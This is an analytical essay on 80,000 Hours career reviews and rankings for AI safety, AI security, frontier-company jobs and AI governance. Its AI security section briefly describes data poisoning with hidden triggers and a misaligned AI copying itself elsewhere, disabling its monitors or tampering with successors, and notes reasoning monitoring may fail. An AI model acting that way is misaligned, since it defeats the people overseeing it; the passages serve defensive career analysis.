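# 80,000 Hours career reviews and their advice on AI careers

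## What a career review is and how careers are ranked

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its name refers to the rough length of a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd, the philosopher William MacAskill and others founded it at Oxford in 2011. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In *80,000 Hours*, Todd (2017) recalls that most career advice at the time covered how to apply for jobs, with little on which job to want.

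A career review is an article in which 80,000 Hours assesses one career path and advises who should consider it. According to Todd, the organisation evaluates how likely people are to succeed in the career, how much good they could do there, and how to get in. 80,000 Hours also publishes problem profiles, which assess world problems. In August 2026 its site had nearly forty problem profiles and about seventy career reviews, on subjects as different as AI security and nursing. Todd's book summarises ten problem profiles, including one on the risks of artificial intelligence, but none of the 28 career reviews it summarises is on AI safety. The closest is a review of the computer science PhD.

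The organisation also runs a job board and offers free one-to-one career advice. Its advisers speak to over a thousand people a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles*, and review writers draw on what the advisers learn.

### The parts of a review

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* is a good example of the format. It opens with a summary headed "In a nutshell": AI may cause a catastrophe, and technical work is one promising way to make that less likely. It then gives short lists of pros and cons. One pro is neglectedness, meaning how few people or resources already go to a problem; other things equal, an extra person adds more when there are fewer. The cons are that jobs are hard to get because the field is short of managers, solutions may be very difficult to find, and there is "a real risk of doing harm".

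The next part, "key facts on fit", covers personal fit, which is how well a particular person is likely to do in a particular career. 80,000 Hours sorts readers by what they can already do. Strong software engineers could apply for some jobs immediately, while somebody who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD is on track to lead research.

Two labels follow, one for the recommendation and one for the status of the review. The long text then covers the case for impact, the work itself, the downsides and the pay, and ends with ways to test one's fit and enter the field. Much of the advice on entry is about career capital, which means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that improve a person's later options.

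The first label on the technical safety review is "Recommended", which 80,000 Hours explains as meaning that this career may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact. The 2015 review *Actuarial science* is labelled "Not usually recommended", and 80,000 Hours advises against the career except for people who fit it exceptionally well. Both labels depend on fit, so "Recommended" does not mean that most readers should apply. It also doesn't show how many people are well suited, what share of applicants find a job, or which of two recommended careers is better.

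The second label describes how much research went into a review. The technical safety review is based on "a medium-depth investigation", the actuarial one is an "exploratory career profile", and 80,000 Hours has called other reviews shallow. The label doesn't measure confidence, though it is easy to misread that way. A medium-depth investigation of a young field can still end in guesswork, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges in the technical safety review that "we're uncertain about all of this".

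The label also carries no date. The actuarial review was still on the site in August 2026, complete with a staff opinion from mid-2015, and 80,000 Hours tells readers to take some of its older reviews "with a pinch of salt". The names of the reviewers, where a review has them, are probably more useful than the label. Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton and Rohin Shah checked the technical safety review, and a reader can look up what they work on. (Shah has also been on 80,000 Hours' own list of external advisers, so this is a check by a knowledgeable friend rather than by a stranger.)

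### Scores out of five

In the mid-2010s, 80,000 Hours gave careers numerical scores. *In which career can you make the most difference?*, from early 2014, ranks sixteen careers for a motivated, altruistic graduate in their twenties. It scores each career from 1 to 5 on four factors: career capital, the good a person does directly through the work, the money they could donate, and their chances to promote good causes. Career capital counts three times as much as each of the other factors.

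Tech entrepreneurship came first with 26, from scores of 5, 3, 5 and 3 (3 × 5 + 3 + 5 + 3). Consulting came second with 23.5. British party politics was third with 21, above founding effective nonprofits with 22. Every other position matches the weighted sums, so someone must have placed this one by judgement. 80,000 Hours warned that the scores were only relative and indicated no scale, with a 5 meaning "very good" compared with the other careers on the list. It is therefore doubtful whether they can be added at all. The organisation called the whole exercise a set of "informed judgement calls". None of the sixteen careers was in AI.

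Individual reviews had scores too, including one for "ease of competition". One critic complained that 80,000 Hours never explained how it arrived at these ratings or what they meant, so a student who saw a 2 could not tell whether one in five applicants succeeded or one in five hundred. The organisation replied that the score was only a quick summary of longer passages on entry and fit, and conceded that its shallow reviews covered those topics less well than its medium-depth ones.

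The better reviews now give tests that a person can try. In the technical safety review, 80,000 Hours quotes the safety team at Google DeepMind, a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable models). The team would probably want to interview an engineer who shares its interests and can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic, another frontier AI company, would interview anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work.

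This answers half of the complaint, since a reader now knows what standard to reach and can find out without much effort whether they can reach it. But they still don't know their odds of being hired. An interview doesn't guarantee a job, and a few employers' rough thresholds don't show how many other applicants also pass them. The improvement is also uneven across the site. The actuarial review, for example, says only that entry is "fairly competitive".

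### How the research works

When researchers at 80,000 Hours take on a new question, they first ask who the relevant experts are and what they would say. The organisation calls the answer "expert common sense" and usually starts from it. It gives fairly high weight to academic literature, and uses preprints and nonprofit reports where there is little of it. Other team members review each article, and for major research the author also sends drafts to several outside researchers and people experienced in the area. Staff try to quantify the main factors, but they don't follow the resulting models blindly because the uncertainties are huge.

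People mostly choose to study a problem because they think it matters, so specialists tend to overrate their own field. 80,000 Hours tries to correct for this by using its own judgement and by asking accomplished generalists who are somewhat removed from the field.

The difficulty is worse for AI because it is unclear who the experts are. When 80,000 Hours posted an earlier version of its principles on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one commenter argued that many prominent computer scientists' lack of worry about AI safety was weak evidence about safety, because they mostly answer questions about progress in AI. The organisation promised to adapt the page. The argument seems right, but if only people who work on AI safety count as experts on it, nearly all the experts will be people who already took the danger seriously.

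80,000 Hours acknowledges a wider version of this worry. Most of its outside advisers share its basic worldview, and it writes that if this worldview is badly mistaken, "it'd likely be hard for us to find out and course correct". It often draws on research by Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is also its biggest funder. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* opens with a disclosure that the review includes interviews with Coefficient's staff and that its author used to work there.

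### From problems to a ranked list

Todd set out the ranking method in a thread of March 2022, 80,000 Hours' *Which career paths are highest-impact?*. It has four steps:

1. List the most pressing global problems.
2. Identify the key bottlenecks, meaning whatever most holds back progress on each problem.
3. Find career paths that help with those bottlenecks and that at least 30 people could pursue.
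4. Rank the paths by impact, assuming that personal fit is the same for each.

The first step affects the ranking most. 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, and a career aimed at a problem that scores badly has little chance of reaching the top of the list, however useful the work may be. The third step removes promising careers that very few people can enter. For example, becoming president of the United States could do enormous good, but an article about it would help almost nobody.

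The fourth step, which readers most easily misunderstand, ranks paths by expected impact while holding fit constant. Expected impact is the good a choice would do in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Holding fit constant means comparing the paths as if one person would be equally good at all of them. Real people are better at some paths than others, and an invented example shows how much this matters.

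Suppose an average entrant to the first-ranked path does 10 units of good a year, and an average entrant to the fifth-ranked path does 6. Nadia has run network security for a hospital for eight years and struggles with mathematics. She would achieve 0.4 times as much as the average entrant in the first path, or 4 units, and 1.5 times as much in the fifth, or 9 units. The fifth path is more than twice as good for her, even though the ranking is correct for the average entrant. With these numbers, the fifth path is better for anyone whose fit for it is more than about 1.7 times (10/6) their fit for the first. Nadia would probably also be more likely to be hired in the fifth path, which would widen the gap.

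Jobs within a path also vary widely. 80,000 Hours says the best openings in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most openings in a higher-ranked one.

Readers can't do Nadia's calculation with real figures, because 80,000 Hours ranks the paths but doesn't publish how much better one is than another. If the first path were a hundred times better than the fifth, hardly anyone's fit could make up the difference. Todd calls the ranking "sketchy" and writes that fit usually outweighs it, which suggests he thinks the differences within the top ten are modest.

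### The lists of 2018 and 2025

80,000 Hours began calling the careers at the top of its list "priority paths" in 2018. Its article *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* described the ten paths as extremely competitive but worth testing for anyone who might suit them. By September 2025 there were eleven, explicitly ranked by impact. The 2018 column below lists the paths in the order used in the announcement.

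| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI policy and strategy | AI governance and policy |
| 2 | AI safety technical research | AI safety technical research |
| 3 | Grantmaking in top problem areas | Biorisk research, strategy and policy |
| 4 | Work in effective altruist organisations | Information security |
| 5 | Operations management | AI hardware |
| 6 | Global priorities research | China-related AI safety and governance |
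| 7 | Biorisk strategy and research | Grantmaking |
| 8 | China specialists | Building the effective altruism community |
| 9 | Earning to give in quantitative trading | Nuclear weapons safety and security |
| 10 | Decision-making psychology | Operations management |
| 11 | | Global priorities research |

The top two careers swapped places in 2022, when Todd put technical research first because demand for safety engineers had risen, and the organisation reversed the order again in 2024. The 2022 update also changed the list in response to a new bottleneck. More money had become available for the top problems, so the shortage was now of people to found projects. 80,000 Hours therefore added a path for founders and moved earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) off the top list. Operations management, which had dropped off the list some years before, returned because new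 organisations needed to grow fast. By 2025 the founders' path was no longer on the ranked list.

Most of the changes over the seven years concern AI. A path about AI in China replaced the broad path for China specialists, on the reasoning that China may well build the most powerful systems at some point in the next 50 years. Information security and AI hardware are new. All of the first six paths in 2025 except biorisk are wholly or partly about AI. The eleven paths seem to have been stable for a while, since a prediction-market question, *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* (2024), gives the same eleven from December 2023 onwards. 80,000 Hours shifted its strategy towards AI in 2025, and by June 2026 it had replaced the ranking with *Top career paths*, an unranked page of 24 careers, six of them labelled "Key bottleneck".

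### Who decides the order

In 2023 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum named Vasco asked 80,000 Hours to be more open about how it produced its rankings. Vasco wanted to know whether it added up the personal ratings of staff and advisers and, if so, whose ratings it used and how it weighted them. Vasco asked because of the organisation's influence. In a 2022 survey of about 3,480 people in effective altruism, 58% said 80,000 Hours was an important factor in their getting involved.

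Arden, the website director, replied that there is no vote. Arden surveys staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discusses them with colleagues, and then decides as the "point person" for the list. Arden tries to arrive at a ranking the organisation can stand behind, but acknowledged that "my views can be expected to have an outsized influence". The previous list also has a large influence, because Arden treats it as a starting estimate and moves away from it as new evidence comes in. Arden ranks paths lower or leaves them off the list if very few people could follow them. At the time, the organisation had two research staff.

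80,000 Hours had dropped numbers because the rough calculations did not drive its views and gave "a misleading sense of precision". Vasco suggested a formal method for combining opinions, or a new scoring model built on the factors that do drive the views. Arden was unsure that this deserved to be a priority and expected the false precision to return. That is a reasonable worry about publishing a score, but a weaker reason for keeping the surveys private, as 80,000 Hours does, since a simple table of how much the advisers disagreed would make the ranking look less precise.

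Another participant, a university teacher, hesitated to send students to 80,000 Hours unless they already accepted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Arden answered that the organisation was not trying to be partisan and simply reported what it found most pressing. The teacher and Arden can both be right, because the career ranking is based on 80,000 Hours' own list of problems. A student who cares mainly about people or animals alive today would start from a different list and so arrive at different careers.

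Arden also explained that 80,000 Hours changes rankings more often in response to surveys, feedback or events than after rewriting a review. A path's ranking may therefore be newer than the review meant to justify it. But 80,000 Hours also uses earlier lists as a starting point, so a career can keep its place for years without anyone reassessing it.

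## The reviews of technical safety research and information security

Technical safety research held first or second place from 2018 until 80,000 Hours stopped ranking careers. 80,000 Hours published the present review in June 2023 and last marked it as updated in August 2024. In the copy online in August 2026, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Within a few decades, companies may build AI systems that transform society, and these could pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its control over its own future.
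2. Technical research can find ways to prevent the dangerous behaviour.
3. Very few people do this research, so one more person adds a lot.
4. Anyone well suited to the work should therefore consider it.

### How well the argument holds

80,000 Hours is mainly concerned about misalignment, where an AI system aims at things people don't want. Such a system might carry out plans that take away people's influence over the world. Governments could also misuse a system that does exactly what they ask. The review discusses these risks briefly because the organisation presents its argument and the best objections to it in its problem profile on AI. It tells readers that they might do more good by working on something else if the objections are right.

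The organisation calls the problem "moderately tractable" and stresses how uncertain it is whether research can help. A useful solution must keep working as systems become more capable, and it must leave the system competitive with less safe ones, or companies won't adopt it. Researchers disagree strongly about which approaches could meet these requirements. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that someone in the field will think their work useless, whichever approach they choose.

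Someone may also think technical safety research is harmful. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people rate highly. The method made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. This is probably the weakest point in the argument for the career. Technical research as a whole could lower the risk even if one person's project raises it, and a newcomer would find it hard to tell which their project does.

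The claim that few people do the work rests on a 2022 estimate of around 300. A footnote gives a range of 76 to 536 full-time workers, with 90% confidence. On the common rough assumption that the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there, that value is about seven times as high at the bottom of the range as at the top. The estimate is now four years old. In the 2023 text, 80,000 Hours wrote that there "are" about 300 people, and it has since changed the sentence to say that this was its estimate in 2022. The change is honest but leaves readers without a current figure. 80,000 Hours writes in its review of frontier companies that the field "has grown a lot in the last few years", so technical research is probably less neglected than readers would infer from the 2022 estimate.

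The $222,000 salary figure is even older. It is the median pay of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020 and is not specific to safety researchers.

The conclusion is only that a well-suited person should consider the career, so a reader could accept it despite a good deal of doubt about these numbers, but not if they rejected the danger itself.

### Roles and tests of fit

Empirical researchers experiment on current models. They might design and run a test for a dangerous ability, or study a network's inner workings to explain its behaviour. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that nobody has built yet. They look for properties that a safe system should have, then try to design algorithms with those properties or ways to check for them. One of their open problems is how to get an advanced AI to report honestly what it believes. 80,000 Hours treats the two kinds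 of work as ends of a spectrum, with fewer jobs at the theoretical end.

The review of technical safety research also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and manage a team, from contributors, who carry out the research. Empirical contributors need to be very good programmers. Leads program less and need more "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours thinks leads probably have more impact in general but that fit for the role matters more.

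The tests of fit vary with the role:

- Empirical contributors can use the Google DeepMind and Anthropic tests from earlier: reproducing a paper, or making a difficult improvement to a major library.
- Theoretical researchers should be people who could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, had they aimed for it as undergraduates. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was open to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.
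- Would-be leads can ask whether they could get into a good machine learning PhD. A place in a top-20 programme probably takes a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

The tests for empirical contributors are the most outdated. In 2023, reproducing a paper showed that someone could turn a written method into working code and keep going when the code failed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and someone with a good coding agent can reproduce many papers quickly without understanding them. An employer can still learn something from how a candidate chose the paper, checked the result and explained any difference from the published numbers, but those skills are closer to the research taste that 80,000 Hours expects of leads.

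Theorists have a similar problem. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's model Claude helped solve a mathematical problem in 2026 that had been open for 87 years, so the ability to produce a proof is also weaker evidence than it was. People can still easily find out whether they enjoy the work by trying it by hand, though the job may no longer consist of what they tried.

### Whether to do a PhD

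Most research leads have a PhD, which takes four to six years, and many applicants first spend a year or two as research assistants to get in. 80,000 Hours advises that the decision to do a PhD shouldn't depend much on when advanced AI will arrive. People differ so much in their fit for particular roles that a good match probably matters more than a delay. The arrival date is also very uncertain, and a student can do useful research during the PhD or drop out if advanced AI starts to look close.

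The review still describes transformative AI as plausible by the end of the 2030s. But 80,000 Hours shifted towards AI in 2025 because it thought frontier companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. AGI here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. In a later article, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

The value of a PhD depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose that safety research counts only until then, that a PhD takes five years, and that a year of PhD work is worth half a year in a research job. If AI is 15 years away, the PhD must make a person 1.25 times as productive afterwards to match starting a research job now (2.5 + 10 × 1.25 = 15). If it is eight years away, the PhD must make them about 1.8 times as productive. If it is five years away or less, no gain in skill can make up for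 the lost research.

The advice is much stronger if the PhD research is itself good safety work. The five years are then not lost, and any gain in skill is a bonus whenever advanced AI arrives. 80,000 Hours suggests choosing a topic relevant to safety, "all else equal", but given its own forecasts, it should probably make such a topic a condition.

### From information security to AI security

80,000 Hours added information security to its top careers in April 2023, partly because safety research achieves little if a less careful group can steal a model and remove its safeguards. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) also cites the danger that poor security could contribute to a race between developers, and the difficulty AI companies had in filling security jobs. The career carried little personal risk, because someone who never reached an important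 organisation would still have skills that other employers want.

Jarrah Bloomfield wrote the information security review of that period, which covers far more than AI. It opens with the theft of emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chair in 2016, and lists biology laboratories, grantmakers and governments among the places that need protection. Bloomfield considered security a fairly safe career morally, because hacking an organisation often hurts people who trusted it with their data, even when the organisation itself does no good. The main drawback was "security theatre", where an organisation wants to pass audits but cares little about being secure.

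Bloomfield also argued that security staff do better work if they understand their employer's mission. When the review appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was surprised by this and asked why organisations couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain their needs. A reply described an altruistic company whose contractors wrote a policy telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale, although it wanted security for other reasons. The example is believable for a small organisation that buys in general advice, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier company with its own security department needs altruists in that department.

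80,000 Hours still listed the older review in its menu of AI careers in April 2026. By June it had a new review, *AI security*, which deals only with AI and covers three kinds of work.

| What needs protection | From whom | How this lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, training data and deployed models | States, terrorists and thieves, including employees | Fewer dangerous groups get powerful models, and attackers can't plant hidden behaviour |
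| The systems in which an AI works | The AI itself, if it is misaligned | The AI can't copy itself elsewhere, disable its monitors or tamper with its successors |
| Agreements to limit AI | Companies and governments that cheat | Rivals can check on each other, so they have less reason to race |

A model's weights are the learned numbers that, according to the research organisation RAND, encode its core capabilities, so anyone who copies them has the model. An attacker who can't steal the weights might instead poison the training data by adding examples that make the model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. Protection against the AI itself, often called AI control, starts by assuming that training may have failed. The defender treats the model much like an employee who might be a spy, except that it works faster than a person and may have wider access.

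Checking compliance with AI agreements is the least familiar of these jobs. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British hardware laboratory that tests one method, which reruns a data centre's work on a separate server and checks that the agreed model accounts for all the network traffic. Milton told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on verifying how AI chips are used. He said that if the United States and China agreed to pause AI training next month, they could confirm the pause only by shutting down data centres.

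That is better evidence of neglectedness than the count of 300 technical researchers, because it is recent and concerns one well-defined job. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* reports that AI security more broadly grew from two part-time people to a few dozen.

The intended reader has changed as well. Bloomfield wrote partly for students and IT help desk workers, with advice on degrees and certificates. 80,000 Hours now wants people who already have security experience, because it thinks they can learn what they need about AI faster than an AI specialist can learn security. It advises them to apply at once. Nadia, the hospital network specialist in the earlier example, is close to the ideal candidate. Beginners get a shorter list of suggestions, such as quickly becoming expert in one narrow area. Focusing on experienced people seems right if time is short, but it gives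 up some of the appeal of the old review, which described a safe career for almost anyone with technical aptitude.

Security work also looks less clearly harmless than it did in 2023. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that whoever controls a secure and obedient AI could use it to seize power. Securing a company's models against theft doesn't protect the public from misuse by the company itself.

80,000 Hours' related review, *AI hardware*, recommends that people who know about chips help governments monitor or limit the computing power used for AI. The organisation estimated that 13 to 32 people were working on this full-time in mid-2023, and warned that hardware experts could also speed up AI development by making chips cheaper.

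### Working at a frontier AI company

Many jobs in safety research and security are at frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours' recommendation on whether to take one is "it's complicated". The organisation surveyed people it regards as experts three times for the review, and its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* reports that even those with similar views of the risks disagreed about these jobs.

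The first argument for working at an AI company is that safety researchers there can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and staff who write safety policies can talk to the people who will have to follow them. A responsible company may also influence its rivals. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied the release of models to safety measures, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones. The jobs also offer some of the best career capital available, since employees see where the technology is going and meet many of the people who will shape it.

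The case against these jobs is that most of them speed up the development of dangerous systems. Researchers do this by building larger models, and staff in sales, fundraising or human resources do it by helping the company grow. 80,000 Hours advises against such roles unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. It considers avoiding work that mainly hastens transformative AI a reasonable rule of thumb, but not an absolute one. For example, a delay now might lead to faster and more dangerous progress later if the supply of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

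80,000 Hours isn't convinced by some applicants' argument that taking a job makes no difference because somebody else would take it. A company usually picks the person it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, the chosen candidate will probably do more harm than the runner-up would.

Working at an AI company can also distort an employee's judgement, because people tend to absorb their colleagues' views and high pay makes it hard to leave. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours therefore advises employees to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit.

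The organisation has grown more wary over time. The older *AI safety researcher career review* welcomed safety-minded people on ordinary AI teams, where they could promote concern for safety. In 2023, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* described the top three companies as "reasonably inclined towards safety". A May 2024 copy of *Should you work at a leading AI company?* still credited "many roles" with high potential to reduce risks, but the August revision changed "many" to "some". In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned.

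Several of those events happened at OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he returned within days. Senior members of its "superalignment" safety team then resigned over a lack of support. The company had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to the team's work but reportedly didn't deliver it.

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that a listing isn't an endorsement of the employer, and that the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to jobs directly in safety or information security. That limit addresses the harm from jobs that speed up AI, but it doesn't fully answer Arnold. The members of OpenAI's superalignment team had the kind of job that Barnes kept on the board, and they left because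 they couldn't do it properly.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, went further in 2026 and publicly pleaded with company staff to reassess their roles and move if they could do more good elsewhere. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, many technical staff, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, believed that AI could take over AI research entirely as early as 2027, or in 2028 or 2029. Wiblin listed eight ways the situation had changed and called all of them debatable.

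Some of the eight points strengthen the review's existing warnings. Helping to make models more capable looks worse than before, and purely commercial work is needed even less. Others cast doubt on jobs that the review recommends. Wiblin thinks safety tests mislead the public unless they become far more credible, and that patching the visible symptoms of deeper problems is unproductive. Monitoring what models write as they reason will probably stop working without a big push to preserve it. The remaining points are about what staff could do instead, such as work on slowing frontier AI development, organise as a group while they still have influence, or leave for new opportunities outside.

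If Wiblin is right, "safety" in a job title is a poor guide to whether the job is worth taking. The 2024 review advises employees to watch for a change in their role, but it sorts jobs mainly by type. Someone choosing a job now would do better to ask what the work could change within the next two years.

Staff can also have influence by speaking up or resigning, though 80,000 Hours says in the review that this will often make no difference. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, announced on X that they had resigned from Anthropic. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post had 159 million views and put existential risk at the centre of public conversation. Few resignations will get that much attention. In a later episode Wiblin argued that public pressure on the companies had worked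 well for the little effort put into it, and urged more staff to object openly. Wiblin also warned that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers on weak evidence and that Google DeepMind's contracts barred staff from criticising Google for life.

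## The reviews of AI governance, China and national security

Staff who object to what their company is doing can achieve little unless its leaders or a government change their policies. People who work in AI governance try to influence those decisions. 80,000 Hours' main review of the field is Fenwick's *AI governance and policy* (2023), which the organisation condensed for the Effective Altruism Forum as *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*. Governance here means the high-level processes and structures through which societies and organisations make decisions. 80,000 Hours expects national governments and AI developers to matter most, followed by some international organisations and perhaps state or regional governments.

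It describes six kinds of work:

- Government staff write, pass and enforce AI policy, for example as aides in Congress or officials in a federal agency.
- Researchers turn vague ideas into proposals that a government could adopt, or forecast how AI will develop.
- People in industry join a company's policy team or board, where they can push for stronger security and outside testing.
- Advocates and lobbyists press companies and politicians to act. Those with no ties to the industry can more easily ask for a slowdown.
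- Auditors test models for dangerous abilities and check whether companies follow the rules.
- People who work internationally try to build enough trust between countries to prevent a race.

Most of this work affects the safety of models indirectly, by changing what companies and states may do or have reason to do. A law might block the release of a system that fails a safety test, or slow development when safety research has fallen behind. An agreement between rivals reduces the pressure on each to skip the test for fear that another will release first.

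80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers not to aim for one particular high-impact job, since nobody knows which government bodies will matter most in five years. It suggests they build skills and contacts so that they are ready when an opportunity comes. Someone who wants to try research could write responses to existing policy papers for a month or so, and stop if nobody in the field is encouraging. Like the advice on PhDs, the advice to prepare and wait has a much greater downside if advanced AI is only a few years away.

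Fenwick also warns readers to be very careful not to worsen the threats they want to reduce. Advocates might win a policy that crowds out a better one, or describe the dangers in a way that raises tension between countries. Officials might pass a rule that has the opposite of its intended effect, or give the public the impression that the risks are under control. They might also suppress technology that would have done a lot of good. Caution alone can't prevent all of these mistakes, because some come from doing too little. 80,000 Hours concedes that people may never clearly know whether they have made one. Its most practical suggestions are to learn from experienced people and avoid steps that are hard to reverse.

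### From research to implementation

80,000 Hours published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* in 2017, when there was little AI policy to implement. Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined AI policy as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI. The guide separates short-term issues, such as driverless cars, from long-term ones, such as the safety of superintelligent systems. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems.

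The main roles then were research, jobs in government or industry, advocacy, and recruiting others. Brundage favoured research over advocacy because advocates had few good proposals to promote, and he thought implementing long-term policy would probably not become critical for years. The guide already warned that telling governments AI would give them an edge over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely, and that sensational or poor analysis could discredit the field.

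By the time of the next version, 80,000 Hours considered policy work as important as technical research and more neglected. Todd (2021), in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, estimated that there were perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers and only "a handful" of people working on long-term policy. Until shortly before then, technical safety research had room only for people who could quickly become one of the top 30 or so in the field. Policy jobs could absorb hundreds of people. Todd still advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works instead of pushing for a specific proposal.

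Public interest in AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, and Fenwick rewrote the review in 2023. The new version covers auditing as a separate kind of work and is mostly about the US government, which has jurisdiction over the leading companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours still wrote that "there's no roadmap here". A year later, it cited export controls on chips, the EU's AI Act and an American executive order. It also listed proposals under debate, such as clearer liability law and a requirement that companies prepare a "safety case" before deploying a model.

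In its newest review of government work, 80,000 Hours says that implementing ideas is often a bigger bottleneck than having them, which nearly reverses Brundage's preference for research. The organisation still recommends research, but its *AI policy and strategy research* cites several experts who warn that much of this research may prove useless. Even after a government adopts a policy, researchers usually can't tell whether their work made the difference or whether the policy was a good one.

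### Why governance moved to the top

80,000 Hours ranked AI governance above technical safety research in August 2024 and gave nine reasons. The best reason for a general ranking is that governance can reduce several risks at once. Technical safety research mainly addresses misalignment, while governance may also help against catastrophic misuse, lasting totalitarian rule and the possible suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that these other dangers account for most of the bad outcomes. It also considered governance the less developed field, which is a reason to expect an additional person to achieve more there.

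Two other reasons are that decisions to slow or redirect development could give researchers more time, and that even a technical breakthrough will probably need rules to make sure every company uses it. Both points are right, but they don't favour governance over technical research, because extra time helps little if nobody uses it to solve the technical problems, and a law can't make companies adopt a safety method that nobody has developed.

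80,000 Hours also gave political reasons for entering the field in 2024. Governance jobs were multiplying, governments seemed more willing to act than a few years before, and the industry had begun to push back against policies meant to reduce risk, so sensible policies might need more advocates. These are good reasons, but a change of government could undo some of them.

The last three reasons apply to particular people and posts. Many experts were excited about technical governance, which means using technical expertise to shape policy. 80,000 Hours knew of many people with strong technical records who had chosen governance because they thought they could do more there. It had also become clearer that policy positions inside the main AI organisations can be critical. A law graduate couldn't use these reasons to judge whether a junior post in Congress is better than the average research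 job. The choices of technical people are also weaker evidence than they seem, since many people in this community take career advice from 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours acknowledged that the boundary between the two careers is blurry. Someone who designs tests for dangerous abilities, for example, could belong to either. If 80,000 Hours had counted technical governance as technical research, the experts' excitement would have been a reason to leave research in first place. The nine reasons make a good case that governance needed more people, including some who would otherwise have gone into research. They don't show that a typical governance job does more good than a typical research job, and 80,000 Hours said that research would "easily" be many people's best option.

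### The case for working on China

80,000 Hours is more cautious about *China-related AI safety and governance*, which it labels "Sometimes recommended", meaning it will be the best option for some people if their fit is especially good. The review is based on a shallow investigation, which is weak support for a career that 80,000 Hours ranked sixth in 2025, ahead of grantmaking and nuclear security.

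The first of its five arguments is about incentives. The whole world benefits when one country reduces the danger from AI, but that country bears the full cost, including slower progress of its own. Each country therefore does too little, and if each also wants to be first, they may all cut corners. Countries have overcome this kind of problem before, for example to protect the ozone layer, but the rewards for being ahead in AI may make agreement harder. (80,000 Hours notes that competition doesn't always lower safety standards. Drug companies also gain from being first, and regulation and legal liability can hold them back.)

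80,000 Hours argues that China and the United States won't coordinate without deliberate effort. Some theorists expect conflict when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with a dominant power, although scholars dispute whether this theory is sound or applies to the two countries. The two governments also disagree about values and the legitimate uses of technology.

The third argument is that interest in AI safety is growing in China. Rules in force since 2023 require security assessments from generative AI companies, and a 2025 governance framework acknowledges loss of human control as a serious threat. 80,000 Hours infers, with high uncertainty, that the problem is "somewhat tractable". It adds that so few people work on coordination that a newcomer could help found the field, and that knowledge of China would be useful for other problems if the AI plans failed.

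Some of these arguments weaken each other. Hostility between the two countries makes coordination more valuable but less likely to succeed. Growing interest in China makes success more likely but also means more people are already working on the problem.

### How few people work on it

80,000 Hours bases its estimate of neglectedness on two guesses, that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance and that less than 10% of them are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. Together these imply fewer than 100 people, but a paragraph later 80,000 Hours puts the number at "around 100".

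The 10% comes from a count in October 2021 at organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI. Three of the 60 staff at these two organisations, or 5%, worked on China. The 60 were not a random sample of the field. Both organisations are Western and neither specialises in China, so the count could easily have missed the places where most of the relevant people work. Even in a random sample of 60, a count of three would be compatible with a true share of about 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people out of 1,000.

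The count of 1,000 is no more reliable, because it depends heavily on who qualifies. In November 2021, within weeks of that count, Todd said only a "handful" of people were working on long-term policy. The two figures are compatible because Todd included only people with a long-term perspective.

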